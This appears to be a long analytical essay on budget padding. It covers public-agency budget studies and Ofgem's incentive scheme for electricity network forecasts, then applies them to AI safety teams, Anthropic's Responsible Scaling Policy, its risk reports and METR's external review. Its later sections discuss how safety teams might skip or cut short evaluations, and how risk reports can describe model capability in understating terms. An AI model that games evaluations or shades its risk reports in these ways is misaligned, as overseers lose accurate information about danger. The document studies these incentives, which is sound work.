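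In 1983, Miller and Moe noted that most criticism of Niskanen had focused on what he assumed officials want. But the take-it-or-leave-it offer matters just as much. If the legislature in the example could learn the cost and order 40 inspections at 60 each, the official's ambitions would do no harm. The dissertation *The sponsor strikes back* uses mathematical models to explore how a legislature might get a better deal, whether the agency wants a large budget or slack.

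The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want large budgets. Much of a large budget passes through to contractors, grant recipients or other public bodies, so the official who fought for it gains little. He thought senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small office close to power and hand routine work to someone else. If safety researchers have similar preferences, they might overstate how much compute they need for new research and request too few people to monitor models already in use.

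The evidence that André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected in a 1991 book only partly supported Niskanen's theory. Officials usually ask for more money, but there was little sign that those in fast-growing agencies had much better careers. Budget officials might also judge success by more than growth. Duncombe and Kinney (1987), in *Agency Budget Success*, also considered the share of the request that the legislature funds, good relations with legislators and freedom in how to use the money. An official who cares about any of these has a reason not to ask for too much.

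### Padding because of cuts, and cuts because of padding

In 1964, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described a simpler reason for padding. Agencies pad their requests because they expect reviewers to cut them, and reviewers make cuts because they expect this padding. Frederick Mosher had made much the same observation ten years earlier, writing that an administrator who expects cuts will build up his estimates to the most he can defend, and can think of this as "only common sense and self-protection" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Why managers pad budgets and build empires*, 2019).

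If an agency knows the cut in advance, it can work out what to ask for:

request = need / (1 − cut)

With a need of 100, the results are as follows.

| Reviewer's cut | Padding agency asks for | It receives | Honest agency asks for | It receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One fifth | 125 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| One third | 150 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| One half | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

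An agency that pads its requests to offset expected cuts can double them without changing what it spends, while an honest agency facing the same proportional cuts loses half its budget. Anyone looking only at the requests would think the padding agency was out of control, and the cuts alone would make the reviewer seem to be saving more money each year.

The reason the cuts would keep growing is less obvious. A reviewer who knows that an agency pads its request, and still gets exactly what it needs after the cut, can make the same cut every year. Requests then stay too high but stop rising. They rise further only if the reviewer wants something else, such as a larger cut to boast about. Mosher noted that agencies sometimes pad as a favour to reviewers, who can then announce cuts that do no real damage.

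A reviewer may also be unable to tell which agencies have padded their requests. Suppose two agencies each need 100, but one asks for 100 and the other for 125. The reviewer has 200 to spend, which is enough for both, and cuts each request by 11 per cent to stay within it. The honest agency gets 89 and the other gets 111, which gives the honest agency a good reason to pad its request next year.

Wildavsky also thought that agencies depend on legislators' confidence, which officials can lose if they are caught padding their requests. This limits padding, but only where somebody can check the figures. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas state agencies sometimes pad their numbers or ask for things lawmakers did not have in mind. It adds that lawmakers do not always want to pay for services they have ordered, so a cut does not prove that the request was too large.

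### Whether asking for more pays

Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky tested how regular this behaviour was in a 1966 study of 56 non-defence federal agencies from 1947 to 1963. Their simplest model has two rules, each with some random variation:

request this year = b × last year's appropriation

appropriation this year = a × this year's request

An appropriation is the amount the legislature grants. If an agency always requests a quarter more than its last appropriation (b = 1.25) and Congress always cuts each request by a fifth (a = 0.8), the budget never grows. If Congress cuts each request by only a tenth, the budget grows by 12.5 per cent a year.

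Simple rules like these fitted most agencies well, and the percentages usually stayed the same for years before shifting. If agencies had been padding their requests increasingly to keep ahead of growing cuts, b should have risen gradually and a fallen. The study is therefore some evidence against steady inflation over successive reviews. The good fit alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because last year's figure predicts almost any slowly changing budget.

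Sharkansky (1968), in *Agency Requests, Gubernatorial Support and Budget Success in State Legislatures*, compared the budget success of agencies in 19 states, including only agencies that requested at least $500,000. He defined an agency's "acquisitiveness" as the size of its request relative to its current budget. He measured success both as the share of the request that the agency received and as the growth in its budget.

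Agencies that asked for larger increases generally got a smaller share of what they requested, but their budgets grew faster. For example, an agency with a budget of 100 that asks for 105 might get 103, while one with the same budget that asks for 130 might get 112. The second agency's request is cut by 18 rather than 2, but its budget grows four times as fast.

Large requests were most strongly associated with deep cuts by the governor in states where the governor had a strong veto and spending was high. They were most strongly associated with fast budget growth in states where spending and debt were low. These comparisons rest on few states, which Sharkansky did not choose at random.

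Lance LeLoup and William Moreland reported a similar result in 1978 for agencies in the US Department of Agriculture, covering about 25 years after the Second World War. They used the agencies' original requests, before the department and the president's budget office reviewed them. The agencies differed widely in how much they asked for. Those that asked for more had more cut in review, but their budgets still grew faster.

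The finding that agencies requesting larger increases have their requests cut more deeply is partly a result of arithmetic. Suppose a legislature gave every agency 100 last year and gives each one 105 this year, regardless of what it requests. An agency that asked for 105 gets its full request, while one that asked for 140 gets only 75 per cent, even though the legislature neither suspected padding nor punished anyone.

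Both agencies grow by 5 per cent in this example, so the faster growth needs another explanation. The large requests may have persuaded somebody, or the agencies that made them may have had more work to do. Those agencies may also have expected a favourable answer because they had powerful friends.

There is good evidence that support from more interest groups helps agencies win funding. In *Bureaus, Clients, and Congress*, Meier and Van Lohuizen studied 20 Department of Agriculture bureaus from fiscal 1971 to 1976 and counted the interest groups that testified about each one to congressional subcommittees. The number ranged from none for the National Agricultural Library to 216 for the Agricultural Research Service. Bureaus with more supporting groups grew faster and got more of what they requested, though the strength of the groups' support made no clear difference. An earlier study of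 36 bureaus by Richard Fenno had found no connection between a bureau's growth and the share of its request that it received.

*Partisanship and Purse Strings* (Moncrief and Thompson, 1980) partly repeated Sharkansky's study and found strong support for the idea that state budgeting depends on whether the governor's party controls the legislature. Clarke's *Budget Requests and Agency Head Selection Methods* later tracked more than 500 agencies in thirteen states over time. It found that governors gave elected agency heads from their own party more support for both their current requests and budget growth, while elected heads from the other party got no such advantage.

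Lacking political allies doesn't make an agency's work less necessary. OpenAI's Superalignment team may have had a similar experience. According to most of the anonymous sources, its problems with compute worsened after Sutskever lost his influence.

### Whose request the record shows

A published request may differ greatly from what the agency wanted. In *The President's Budget*, Pasachoff argues that the White House regularly and pervasively uses OMB's budget work to control agencies, as well as to set spending. OMB tells each agency what funding the president's budget will propose for it in a document called a "passback". One passback, obtained by Government Executive (2025), proposed cuts to nearly all the Agriculture Department's programme budgets. A year later, the president asked Congress to cut the department's funding by 19 per cent, to $20.8 billion (Yarrow, 2026, *Trump asks Congress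 to cut one-fifth of USDA's funding*). These proposals are not reliable evidence of what the department's own officials wanted.

The Environmental Protection Agency gives a rough idea of how far a published budget request can differ from what an agency's head sought. Scott Pruitt, who led the agency, reportedly sought $7 billion for fiscal year 2018, but the published request was $5.7 billion, according to climatechange.ie's *Budget losses show secretaries lack White House sway*. That was 31 per cent below the agency's existing funding, which must have been about $8.3 billion. If Congress had kept funding at that level, the agency would have appeared to receive about 145 per cent of its request. Even Pruitt's figure was well below existing funding, and it may have reflected his politics more than his staff's view of the agency's needs.

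This weakens the federal evidence. Davis and his colleagues, like Meier and Van Lohuizen, used requests that the president's budget office had already reviewed. If agencies had padded more every year and the budget office had removed the increase, these figures would not show it. LeLoup and Moreland's data avoid this problem. Sharkansky's do too, because he chose states that published the agency's request separately from the governor's recommendation. However, he warned that his sample may have over-represented states with old-fashioned budget procedures. He also used only the latest budget period for each state, so his study can't show how an agency's requests changed over several reviews.

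The same problem could arise inside an AI company if the head of safety trims her teams' requests before they reach the chief executive. A record of the chief executive's refusals would then leave out most of the padding and restraint.

### Need, ambition and the labels on a request

Even a complete record of requests would not show how much an agency needs. Suppose two agencies each got 100 last year, ask for 125 and receive 100 again. Their records are identical, but one needs 125 and is now short of money, while the other needs 100 and has padded its request by 25.

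A reviewer can split the requested increase into what the agency needs to keep existing programmes going and what it wants for expansion, as John Wanat did in a 1974 study that Meier and Van Lohuizen summarise. The reviewer could then accept growth from rising prices and new legal duties as real and question the rest. But the agency usually decides which part of the request goes under which heading.

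In Washington State, agencies recently classified many items as the cost of maintaining current services, even though the legislature would almost certainly treat them as new policy. Washington Research Council's *Agency budget requests would deepen the already-expected budget shortfall* gives the example of $142 million requested by the Health Care Authority. In Oklahoma, an office under the governor's direct control asked for $32 million more for fiscal year 2027, an increase of 22 per cent. It labeled $10.1 million of this "underfunded mandated responsibilities" and $8 million "unfunded mandated responsibilities". Oklahoma Policy Institute's *Oklahoma agencies outline big needs for next fiscal year* does not object to the request but says the office could just as easily have called it "additional money we need to do our job".

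A safety team may be right when it says a law or company policy requires a new evaluation, but a reviewer would have to read the law or policy to find out.

Current records would allow a larger study than those of the 1960s and 1970s. KGOU (2024), using figures from the Oklahoma House of Representatives' budget portal, reported that state agencies had asked for $13.3 billion, about $833 million or 7 per cent more than they last received. The State of Nebraska's *Agency General Fund Operations and Aid Request Summary* lists each agency's existing budget beside its requests for the next two years. The state's Legislative Council, for example, asked for 9.5 per cent more in the first year and another 9.6 per cent on top of that in the second, before anyone had approved the first increase. Researchers could follow such figures for twenty years to see whether requests rise faster than allocations.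 To see whether padding rises, they would also need a measure of workload, such as the number of cases or inspections.

### Limits on the increase an agency may request

Reviewers can also try to stop the process by limiting requests. Priest's *State agencies ask for budget increases, Regents request most* reports that most of the Arizona agencies whose requests were available online asked for millions of dollars more for fiscal year 2026, and that many hoped to recover money they had just lost in cuts. Agencies padding their requests in response to cuts would do this, but so would agencies with unmet needs. For the following year, the governor's office urged agencies to ask for no more than 2 per cent above their existing general-fund money, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Governor warns of tough budget year ahead for state agencies* (2025).

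A limit like this stops a padded request from growing quickly, but it preserves the results of earlier padding. If two agencies each need 100, and last year the honest one received 80 while the one that pads its requests received 100, they may ask for at most 81.6 and 102 this year. Even if the honest agency gets the full increase every year, it will take 12 years to reach 100. A safety team whose workload doubled in a year would be in a much worse position.

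In the 1990s, Georgia tried a reform called "redirection" that limited how much agencies could ask for. Douglas (1999), in *Agency Strategies and Determinants of Agency Success under Redirection in Georgia*, interviewed budget officials from 29 of the state's 30 agencies and all 19 of the analysts who reviewed their budgets. He promised confidentiality and did not record the interviews, because he thought officials would otherwise be less open about sensitive matters. He thought the reform could both help and harm agencies. An agency that had relied on large requests would have to find another way to win money.

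Neither state's limit gave agencies a reason to reveal that they needed less than the maximum. Ofgem, which regulates Britain's electricity networks, has tried to give companies such a reason by rewarding accurate forecasts.

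## Cost forecasts by British electricity networks under Ofgem's review

Fourteen regional companies run Great Britain's local electricity networks, the cables and substations that carry power from the national grid to homes and businesses. Customers cannot switch to another network, so the regulator, Ofgem, limits what each company may recover through electricity bills. Ofgem resets these limits in a review every few years. The reviews discussed here took effect in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2023, and the next takes effect in 2028.

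In each review a company forecasts how much it needs to spend, and Ofgem sets an allowance. If the company spends less than the allowance, it keeps part of the difference as profit and customers get the rest. If it spends more, it bears part of the excess. The company knows the condition of its network and the price of the work better than Ofgem does. If it can get an allowance of 120 for work that will cost 100, it keeps part of the extra 20 as profit without improving anything.

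A network company has a reason to spend less than its allowance, so its later spending is a rough check on its forecast. A government agency's accounts are little help in judging whether it asked for too much, because it usually spends whatever it receives.

### The benchmark of 2004

In the 2004 review, the companies asked for about 50 per cent more than they were spending on investment. Ofgem's consultants, PB Power, made their own estimate of what each company needed, which served as the benchmark. The figures for three of the seven ownership groups are in millions of pounds at 2002/03 prices and come from Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004).

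| | Spent 2000–05 | Company forecast 2005–10 | Benchmark | Allowance | Share of savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Power Distribution | 412 | 440 | 440 | 462 | 40% |
| ScottishPower | 493 | 830 | 698 | 765 | 31% |
| EDF | 981 | 1,760 | 1,440 | 1,592 | 29% |
| All 14 companies | 3,882 | 5,798 | 5,216 | 5,623 | 34% |

EDF forecast that it would spend 79 per cent more than in the previous five years. PB Power's independent estimate was lower but still 47 per cent above past spending, so it supported more than half of the increase EDF wanted. A reviewer who only compared the request with past spending would have missed this.

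The rest of the gap may have reflected real costs rather than padding. EDF's London network had the highest forecast relative to its benchmark, at 135 per cent, but also an unusually large proportion of old fluid-filled cables. Ofgem accepted that replacing many of them would be harder for EDF than for the others, and left open whether to allow more money for this later.

### A menu of contracts

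The last two columns of the table come from a scheme that Ofgem introduced in this review as a sliding scale and later renamed the Information Quality Incentive. A company that forecast higher spending got a larger allowance, but it kept a smaller share of any savings and received a smaller extra payment or a penalty.

Ofgem published the terms as a matrix in which the benchmark is always 100. These are two of its nine columns:

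| | Company forecasts 100 | Company forecasts 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 105 | 110 |
| Share of savings or overspending | 40% | 30% |
| Extra payment | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Reward if it spends 80 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| Reward if it spends 100 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Reward if it spends 120 | −3.5 | −2.4 |

The rewards follow from one formula:

reward = (allowance − actual spending) × share + extra payment

Suppose a company expects to spend 100. If it forecasts 100, it underspends its allowance by 5, keeps 40 per cent of that (2), and receives an extra payment of 2.5, for a total of 4.5. If it pads its forecast to 120, it underspends by 10 and keeps 30 per cent (3), but the extra payment falls to 0.6. Its total is then 3.6, which is 0.9 less than it would have received without padding.

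A company that expects to spend 120 loses less by forecasting 120 than by forecasting 100 to look efficient. If it forecasts 100, it overspends its allowance by 15, bears 40 per cent of that and loses 3.5 overall, compared with 2.4 if it forecasts 120. The menu therefore penalises forecasts that are too low as well as those that are too high. Unlike a cap, it also lets a company overspend if it bears part of the excess.

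Each allowance is three quarters of the benchmark plus one quarter of the company's forecast, plus 5. Adding £1 to a forecast therefore adds only 25p to the allowance. Ofgem set the extra payments so that a company's best choice was to forecast what it expected to spend, whatever that amount was.

The penalty for a small exaggeration was tiny, however. The figures in the matrix closely follow this rule:

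loss from a wrong forecast = (forecast − actual spending)² / 400

A forecast that is 20 too high costs the company about 1, as in the example, while one that is 5 too high costs about 0.06. On a benchmark of £1,000 million, a company could pad its forecast by £50 million and lose about £0.6 million. That loss would hardly deter a manager who thought the padding might be useful for some other reason.

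### When the forecast moves the benchmark

The menu works only if a company's forecast doesn't affect the benchmark, but PB Power and Ofgem had to rely partly on information from the companies to set it.

Suppose a company that expects to spend 100 forecasts 121, and its arguments persuade the consultants to raise the benchmark from 100 to 110. The forecast is now 10 per cent above the benchmark. In that column of the matrix the allowance is 107.5 per cent of the benchmark, or 118.25, the share is 35 per cent, and the extra payment is 1.6 per cent of the benchmark, or 1.76. The company spends 100 and earns:

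(118.25 − 100) × 35% + 1.76 = 8.15

This is far more than the 4.5 it would have earned with an honest forecast. The consultants moved only about halfway towards its figure, but that was enough to make padding profitable.

A company that can revise its forecast can also start high, see what benchmark results, and then lower its forecast to reach a better column. In 2004, after discussions about the benchmark, EDF and ScottishPower asked Ofgem to remove certain items from their forecasts. Ofgem agreed and called it "encouraging" that the scheme had led the companies with the largest gaps to reconsider. Ofgem may have been right, but the revisions alone could not show whether the companies had honestly reconsidered or were acting tactically.

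Before the next review, a paper proposed limiting companies' freedom to revise their bids and giving a stronger reward for low forecasts. NERA (2008), an economics consultancy working for EDF, replied that the proposals rested on a "cursory review of recent experience". EDF had an obvious stake in the outcome. According to Ofgem, all the companies submitted lower forecasts in February 2009 than in August 2008 for that review, but the new forecasts still contained significant increases that Ofgem wanted them to justify.

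### Whether the gap narrowed

The test of the scheme was whether companies later spent what they had forecast. Ofgem extended the scheme from capital spending to total spending and still used it in the review that took effect in 2015. By then, the allowance gave 75 per cent weight to Ofgem's view of costs and 25 per cent to the company's, as FTI Consulting's *Ofgem’s RIIO-ED1 slow track draft determinations* explains.

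In its *RIIO-2 Framework Consultation* (2018), Ofgem estimated that local electricity companies under the scheme had forecast 15 per cent more on average than they were on course to spend. For local gas networks, which had a similar scheme, the excess was over 20 per cent.

| Period | Type of spending | Comparison | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2005–10 | Capital | Forecast with benchmark | 11% |
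| Electricity, 2015–23 | Total | Forecast with expected spending | 15% |
| Gas, from 2013 | Total | Forecast with expected spending | Over 20% |

The figures of 11 and 15 per cent in the first two rows are not directly comparable. They cover different kinds of spending, and the first compares one forecast with another. The second leaves out Western Power Distribution, whose plan Ofgem had approved early, and relies on the companies' own projections for most of the eight years. No published series appears to compare forecasts, benchmarks and actual spending on the same basis for each review, so it is unclear whether padding grew, shrank or stayed the same.

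Networks continued to forecast costs that were too high. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) describes forecasts that were systematically above later costs "over successive price controls". Rising allowances are much weaker evidence of padding. In *Will distribution network operators invest*, the consultancy Oxera expected capital allowances for 2010–15 to be well above what companies spent in 2005–10, but ageing equipment and new renewable generators could have caused that increase without any padding.

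Companies can also spend less than forecast for innocent reasons. Ofgem had given them a fixed amount for rises in wages and material prices beyond general inflation, and those prices then rose less than expected. A company may also find savings it could not have foreseen. Nearly all the network companies told Ofgem that it had not taken factors like these into account. Their objection is reasonable for any single review, but bad luck should sometimes make forecasts too low, and Ofgem repeatedly found them too high.

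The companies' high forecasts seem to have reduced their earnings. Ofgem calculated that the electricity companies it had not approved early could have earned roughly £100 million more if their forecasts had matched their spending. They still expected to earn about £400 million from the scheme and their share of savings. Ofgem probably overstated the lost earnings if it held its own benchmark fixed in this calculation, because lower forecasts might have led it to set a lower benchmark.

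According to Ofgem's figures, the network companies gave up money and made less accurate forecasts than the rules encouraged, unlike the students in the budget experiments, who gave up money to be more honest than the rules required.

### Why Ofgem dropped the scheme

In December 2018 Ofgem proposed removing the scheme from the reviews due to take effect in 2021 for gas and electricity transmission (long-distance) networks and local gas networks. The main reason, given in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2018), was that Ofgem's view of costs was not wholly independent of the companies' forecasts. A company that hoped to influence this view could therefore gain from a high forecast even after paying a penalty.

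Another reason was that companies may dislike losses more than they value gains. Suppose a company is equally likely to spend 80 or 120, an average of 100. With a forecast of 100 it earns 12.5 or loses 3.5, which averages 4.5. With a forecast of 120 it earns 9.6 or loses 2.4, which averages 3.6. The higher forecast earns less on average, but a manager who will have to explain an overspend to the board may prefer it. Ofgem had also seen no evidence that companies paid forecasting staff according to the accuracy of their forecasts.

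The penalty remained too weak to deter moderate padding. Even under the stronger versions of the scheme that Ofgem tested, a company that forecast 15 per cent too much would lose an amount equal to only about 1 per cent of its total spending. The scheme was also complicated, and it did not account for how well a company had justified its costs or planned for uncertainty.

Nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the menu scheme. Some suggested that Ofgem publish the matrix before they submitted their plans, which was sensible, since a company can hardly use the matrix to guide its forecast without seeing it. Ofgem (2018) had considered both this and abolishing the 75/25 rule, but decided that such changes would improve the scheme without fixing its underlying problems. Some other respondents thought the rewards had been too generous, which may help explain why the companies wanted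 to keep the scheme.

### What replaced the menu

Ofgem split the scheme into two parts, one that would reward good plans directly and another that would base a company's share of savings on how well Ofgem could check the company's costs.

Under the 2018 proposal, a company would keep 50 per cent of savings on costs that Ofgem could estimate confidently without relying on the company, for example because similar work had been done at a known price for years. For costs it could not estimate confidently, the figure would be 15 per cent. Ofgem would then average the two according to the size of each cost. In its example, a company plans to spend 500 on work that is easy to check and 500 on work that is not:

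(500 × 50% + 500 × 15%) / 1,000 = 32.5%

A company with half its planned costs hard to check would keep 32.5 per cent of whatever it saved. Companies with more of these costs keep a smaller share, which makes padding less profitable but also gives them less reason to find real savings. Averaging the rate across the whole plan weakens the protection against padding, because a company that pads the hard-to-check half keeps about a third of the padding rather than 15 per cent.

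Under the Business Plan Incentive, Ofgem proposed to score each plan on its quality and on how ambitious its costs were, then reward or penalise the company by up to 2 per cent of its total spending. Companies would not see Ofgem's forecast before submitting theirs. They would also compete with one another, because each reward would shrink as more companies qualified.

Ofgem had some evidence that competition between companies improves their plans. In the review that took effect in 2015, it offered early approval to any company with an especially good plan, and only Western Power Distribution received it. Ofgem had valued early approval at about £250 million, but its consultants later put the figure at around £510 million. Ofgem still thought customers had probably gained despite the cost, because other companies improved their plans in the hope of winning, and because Western Power Distribution's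 costs gave Ofgem a standard for judging the other companies' costs.

For local electricity networks, Ofgem planned similar changes from 2023, with the share of savings again depending on its confidence in the costs, according to Oxera (2020). In December 2025 Ofgem allowed transmission and gas companies 85 per cent of the baseline spending they had requested, compared with 84 per cent in the previous review, and six of the eight companies earned a reward for their plans, according to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. The cuts were almost the same size in both reviews, so there is no sign that padding and cuts were increasing each other, but two reviews are very few. The share of savings stayed at 39 per cent for gas transmission and 50 per cent for local gas networks (Oxera, 2025).

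Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026) sets out the method for the local electricity review that takes effect in April 2028. Companies will base their forecasts on a common regional energy plan that they did not write, which provides a check on the amount of work they forecast. No earlier local electricity review had such a check, according to Oxera's *Ofgem’s RIIO-ED3 SSMD*. In the previous review, Ofgem had to make complicated adjustments afterwards because companies had predicted such different growth in demand. It may have to do so again if the companies' plans are inconsistent.

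### Rewarding work that nobody did

A company can also spend less than its allowance by skipping work, such as replacing an old transformer, and customers may not notice for years. In the matrix, a company that forecasts 100 earns 4.5 if it spends 100, and 12.5 if it skips work worth 20 and spends 80.

Ofgem saw this danger from the start and warned in 2004 that customers should not have to pay twice for the same investment, or pay to clear a backlog from which a company had already profited. It also tied separate payments to the number and length of power cuts. In the later reviews it attached some funding to specific work, with refunds for customers if a company did not deliver it, as Oxera's *RIIO-2 Final Determinations* (2020) describes. Ofgem also planned automatic refunds for work that was no longer needed, so that a company could not profit from the change.

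An AI company would face a worse version of the same problem if it let its safety team keep part of its unused compute for research of the team's choosing. The team could gain by running fewer evaluations or by stopping a test once the first results looked reassuring. Power cuts are easy to count, but a dangerous capability that the team missed may stay hidden until long after release. The company could require the team to return the compute for any evaluation it did not run, but it would need somebody who could tell a thorough evaluation from a quick one.

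### What a company would need for a menu

An AI company would also have difficulty setting a benchmark. Ofgem could compare 14 companies that do much the same work, and it had years of records on what they spent. An AI company usually has one safety team for a given kind of evaluation, and it can't see its competitors' costs. If it asks its own safety team what the work should cost, the team supplies both the request and the benchmark used to judge it.

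It could do better by asking an outside assessor to price the work before seeing the team's request. The assessor would still need information from the team about the model and the tests, but would not start from the team's total. The estimate could be fairly good for a test that the team has run on several earlier models, but might be little more than a guess for one that nobody has run before. A strict menu would then penalise the team for the assessor's mistake.

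For this reason, Ofgem's later approach would probably suit a safety team better than the original menu. The company could hold the team closely to its forecast for routine evaluations and much more loosely for new research. It could also record what the team forecast, what it used, and the reasons for any difference, which would take little work. After a few model releases, the record would show whether the team's forecasts were usually too high or usually too low.

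A menu might not change the team's behaviour much. People who believe that a missed danger could cause a disaster may care little about a bonus for accurate forecasting, and they have good reason to fear running out of compute halfway through an evaluation. They would tend to forecast high, as cautious network managers did. A team under pressure from executives might instead forecast low. The menu would penalise a low forecast too if the team later spent what it needed, but the executives could prevent the overspend by refusing the extra compute, which would make the forecast look accurate. Ofgem's companies, by contrast, were free to spend more than their allowance.

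## Anthropic's risk reports and their independent assessors

Ofgem is separate from the networks it regulates, but an AI company's own employees usually write its risk assessments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its assessments and its rules for making them, so outsiders can see who writes and approves them. Some outsiders have also reviewed the assessments.

### Who writes and approves a risk report

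Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports.

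Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models.

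Anthropic informs its board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the decision afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. Anthropic needs the approval of both bodies only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In all other cases, the chief executive, who also has to keep the company competitive, makes the final decision on risk jointly with one member of staff.

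Other employees have some ways to object. At least 200 receive the complete report. Until July, Anthropic had promised it to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it narrowed access because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Any employee can also anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

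### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic lists its planned safety work in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company publishes a redacted version and reports whether it has met the goals, but does not treat them as firm commitments. It publishes them partly to help safety work get resources, since that work needs help and sometimes sacrifices from other parts of the company and can conflict with commercial priorities. A team that needs chips for a published goal can remind executives that outsiders will notice if the company misses it.

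OpenAI's Superalignment team could also cite a public promise, but it was for a quantity of compute, while Anthropic's goals are for results. The policy does not require the Roadmap to include a budget. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on protecting the company against the world's best-resourced attackers. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project takes far fewer resources than finishing it, so meeting this goal does not show that the researchers have what they need. The new goals may also cost more to meet, in which case requests would grow from one Roadmap to the next even if no one padded them.

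If a team can't get enough resources to meet a goal, the company may be tempted to lower it. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to reach it, and each risk report must describe missed goals and changes to the Roadmap. Readers can so see some effects of a shortage, but not what the team requested or who refused it.

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions on the basis of the risk assessments, and also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" for carrying out the policy. There is a good argument for combining these roles, because someone who understands the danger is well placed to insist on the staff and compute to deal with it. But if a lack of compute made the tests inadequate, the officer could not criticise them without admitting to having failed to secure enough. NASA's head of shuttle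 safety was in a similar position when he had to assess his own activities. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring that a board member be among those who receive any complaint about the officer's conduct.

### Rules for outside reviewers

The policy requires external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review in other cases, but treats this as an experiment because no established procedure exists.

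Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request an external review of all or part of a risk report. The Trust can do this even if neither condition holds, although the resulting review may be private. Version 3.2 also gave the Trust power to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and required the company to brief the Trust regularly.

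Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and must know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the reviewers and the reviewers' superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers should have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continued work with it and similar companies. That last test is weak, because a firm that earned 90 per cent of its revenue from AI companies could pass it. The policy does not specify who pays for a review.

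The Trust can reject a reviewer, but Anthropic proposes the candidates. This gives Anthropic some of the influence that came with choosing the members of Team B. A trustee who wanted a harsher reviewer would have to keep rejecting candidates until Anthropic proposed one.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but the terms it offers are fairly generous. The reviewer gets the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for published comments within 30 days. The reviewer may criticise the company's conduct and must judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

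The reviewer also recommends ways to reduce the risk, but does not have to consider whether the safety teams have enough resources or have asked for too much. A team that overstated the resources it needs could therefore pass an external review without anyone noticing.

### Thin support for a low estimate

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. One section assessed the danger of automated research, in which AI could do the work of whole research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. Its evidence included a survey of 16 of its employees about their use of the model.

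METR reviewed this section with access to some non-public material and published its findings in May. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In one case, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

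Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that a model cannot do a researcher's job, up to about 17 per cent of the staff could still believe that it can, by the usual statistical standard. A larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but if most of the staff misjudged the model in the same direction, it would not correct the error.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that could be dangerous too.

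METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. But by the time of its review, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The delay gave METR better evidence, but the review appeared about three months after the report, too late to affect the model's release.

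METR's criticism was that a low estimate had thin support, so the case does not show a safety team exaggerating a danger to get a larger budget. It is not clear evidence of restraint either. Pressure to release a model might lead a team to accept weak evidence that the model was safe, but so might a lack of time or inexperience with surveys. The review had some effect, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review of the planned changes.

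### A factor of just under two

The next dispute was about how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. Under Anthropic's policy, one way to cross the automated-research threshold is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, if automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. Twice as fast means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, from three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient. At double the rate, a year would bring:

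9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic sets this threshold, judges whether it has crossed it and can change the definition, as it did in July 2026 in version 3.4. The company said it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It argued that there could then be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The argument is reasonable and Anthropic published it, but the change made the threshold harder to cross shortly before the next risk report.

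Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, in a redacted public version and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two.

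METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the factor was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If that figure measures the rate of progress in Anthropic's example, a year would bring about a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold at a factor of exactly two. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company was still well short of the threshold.

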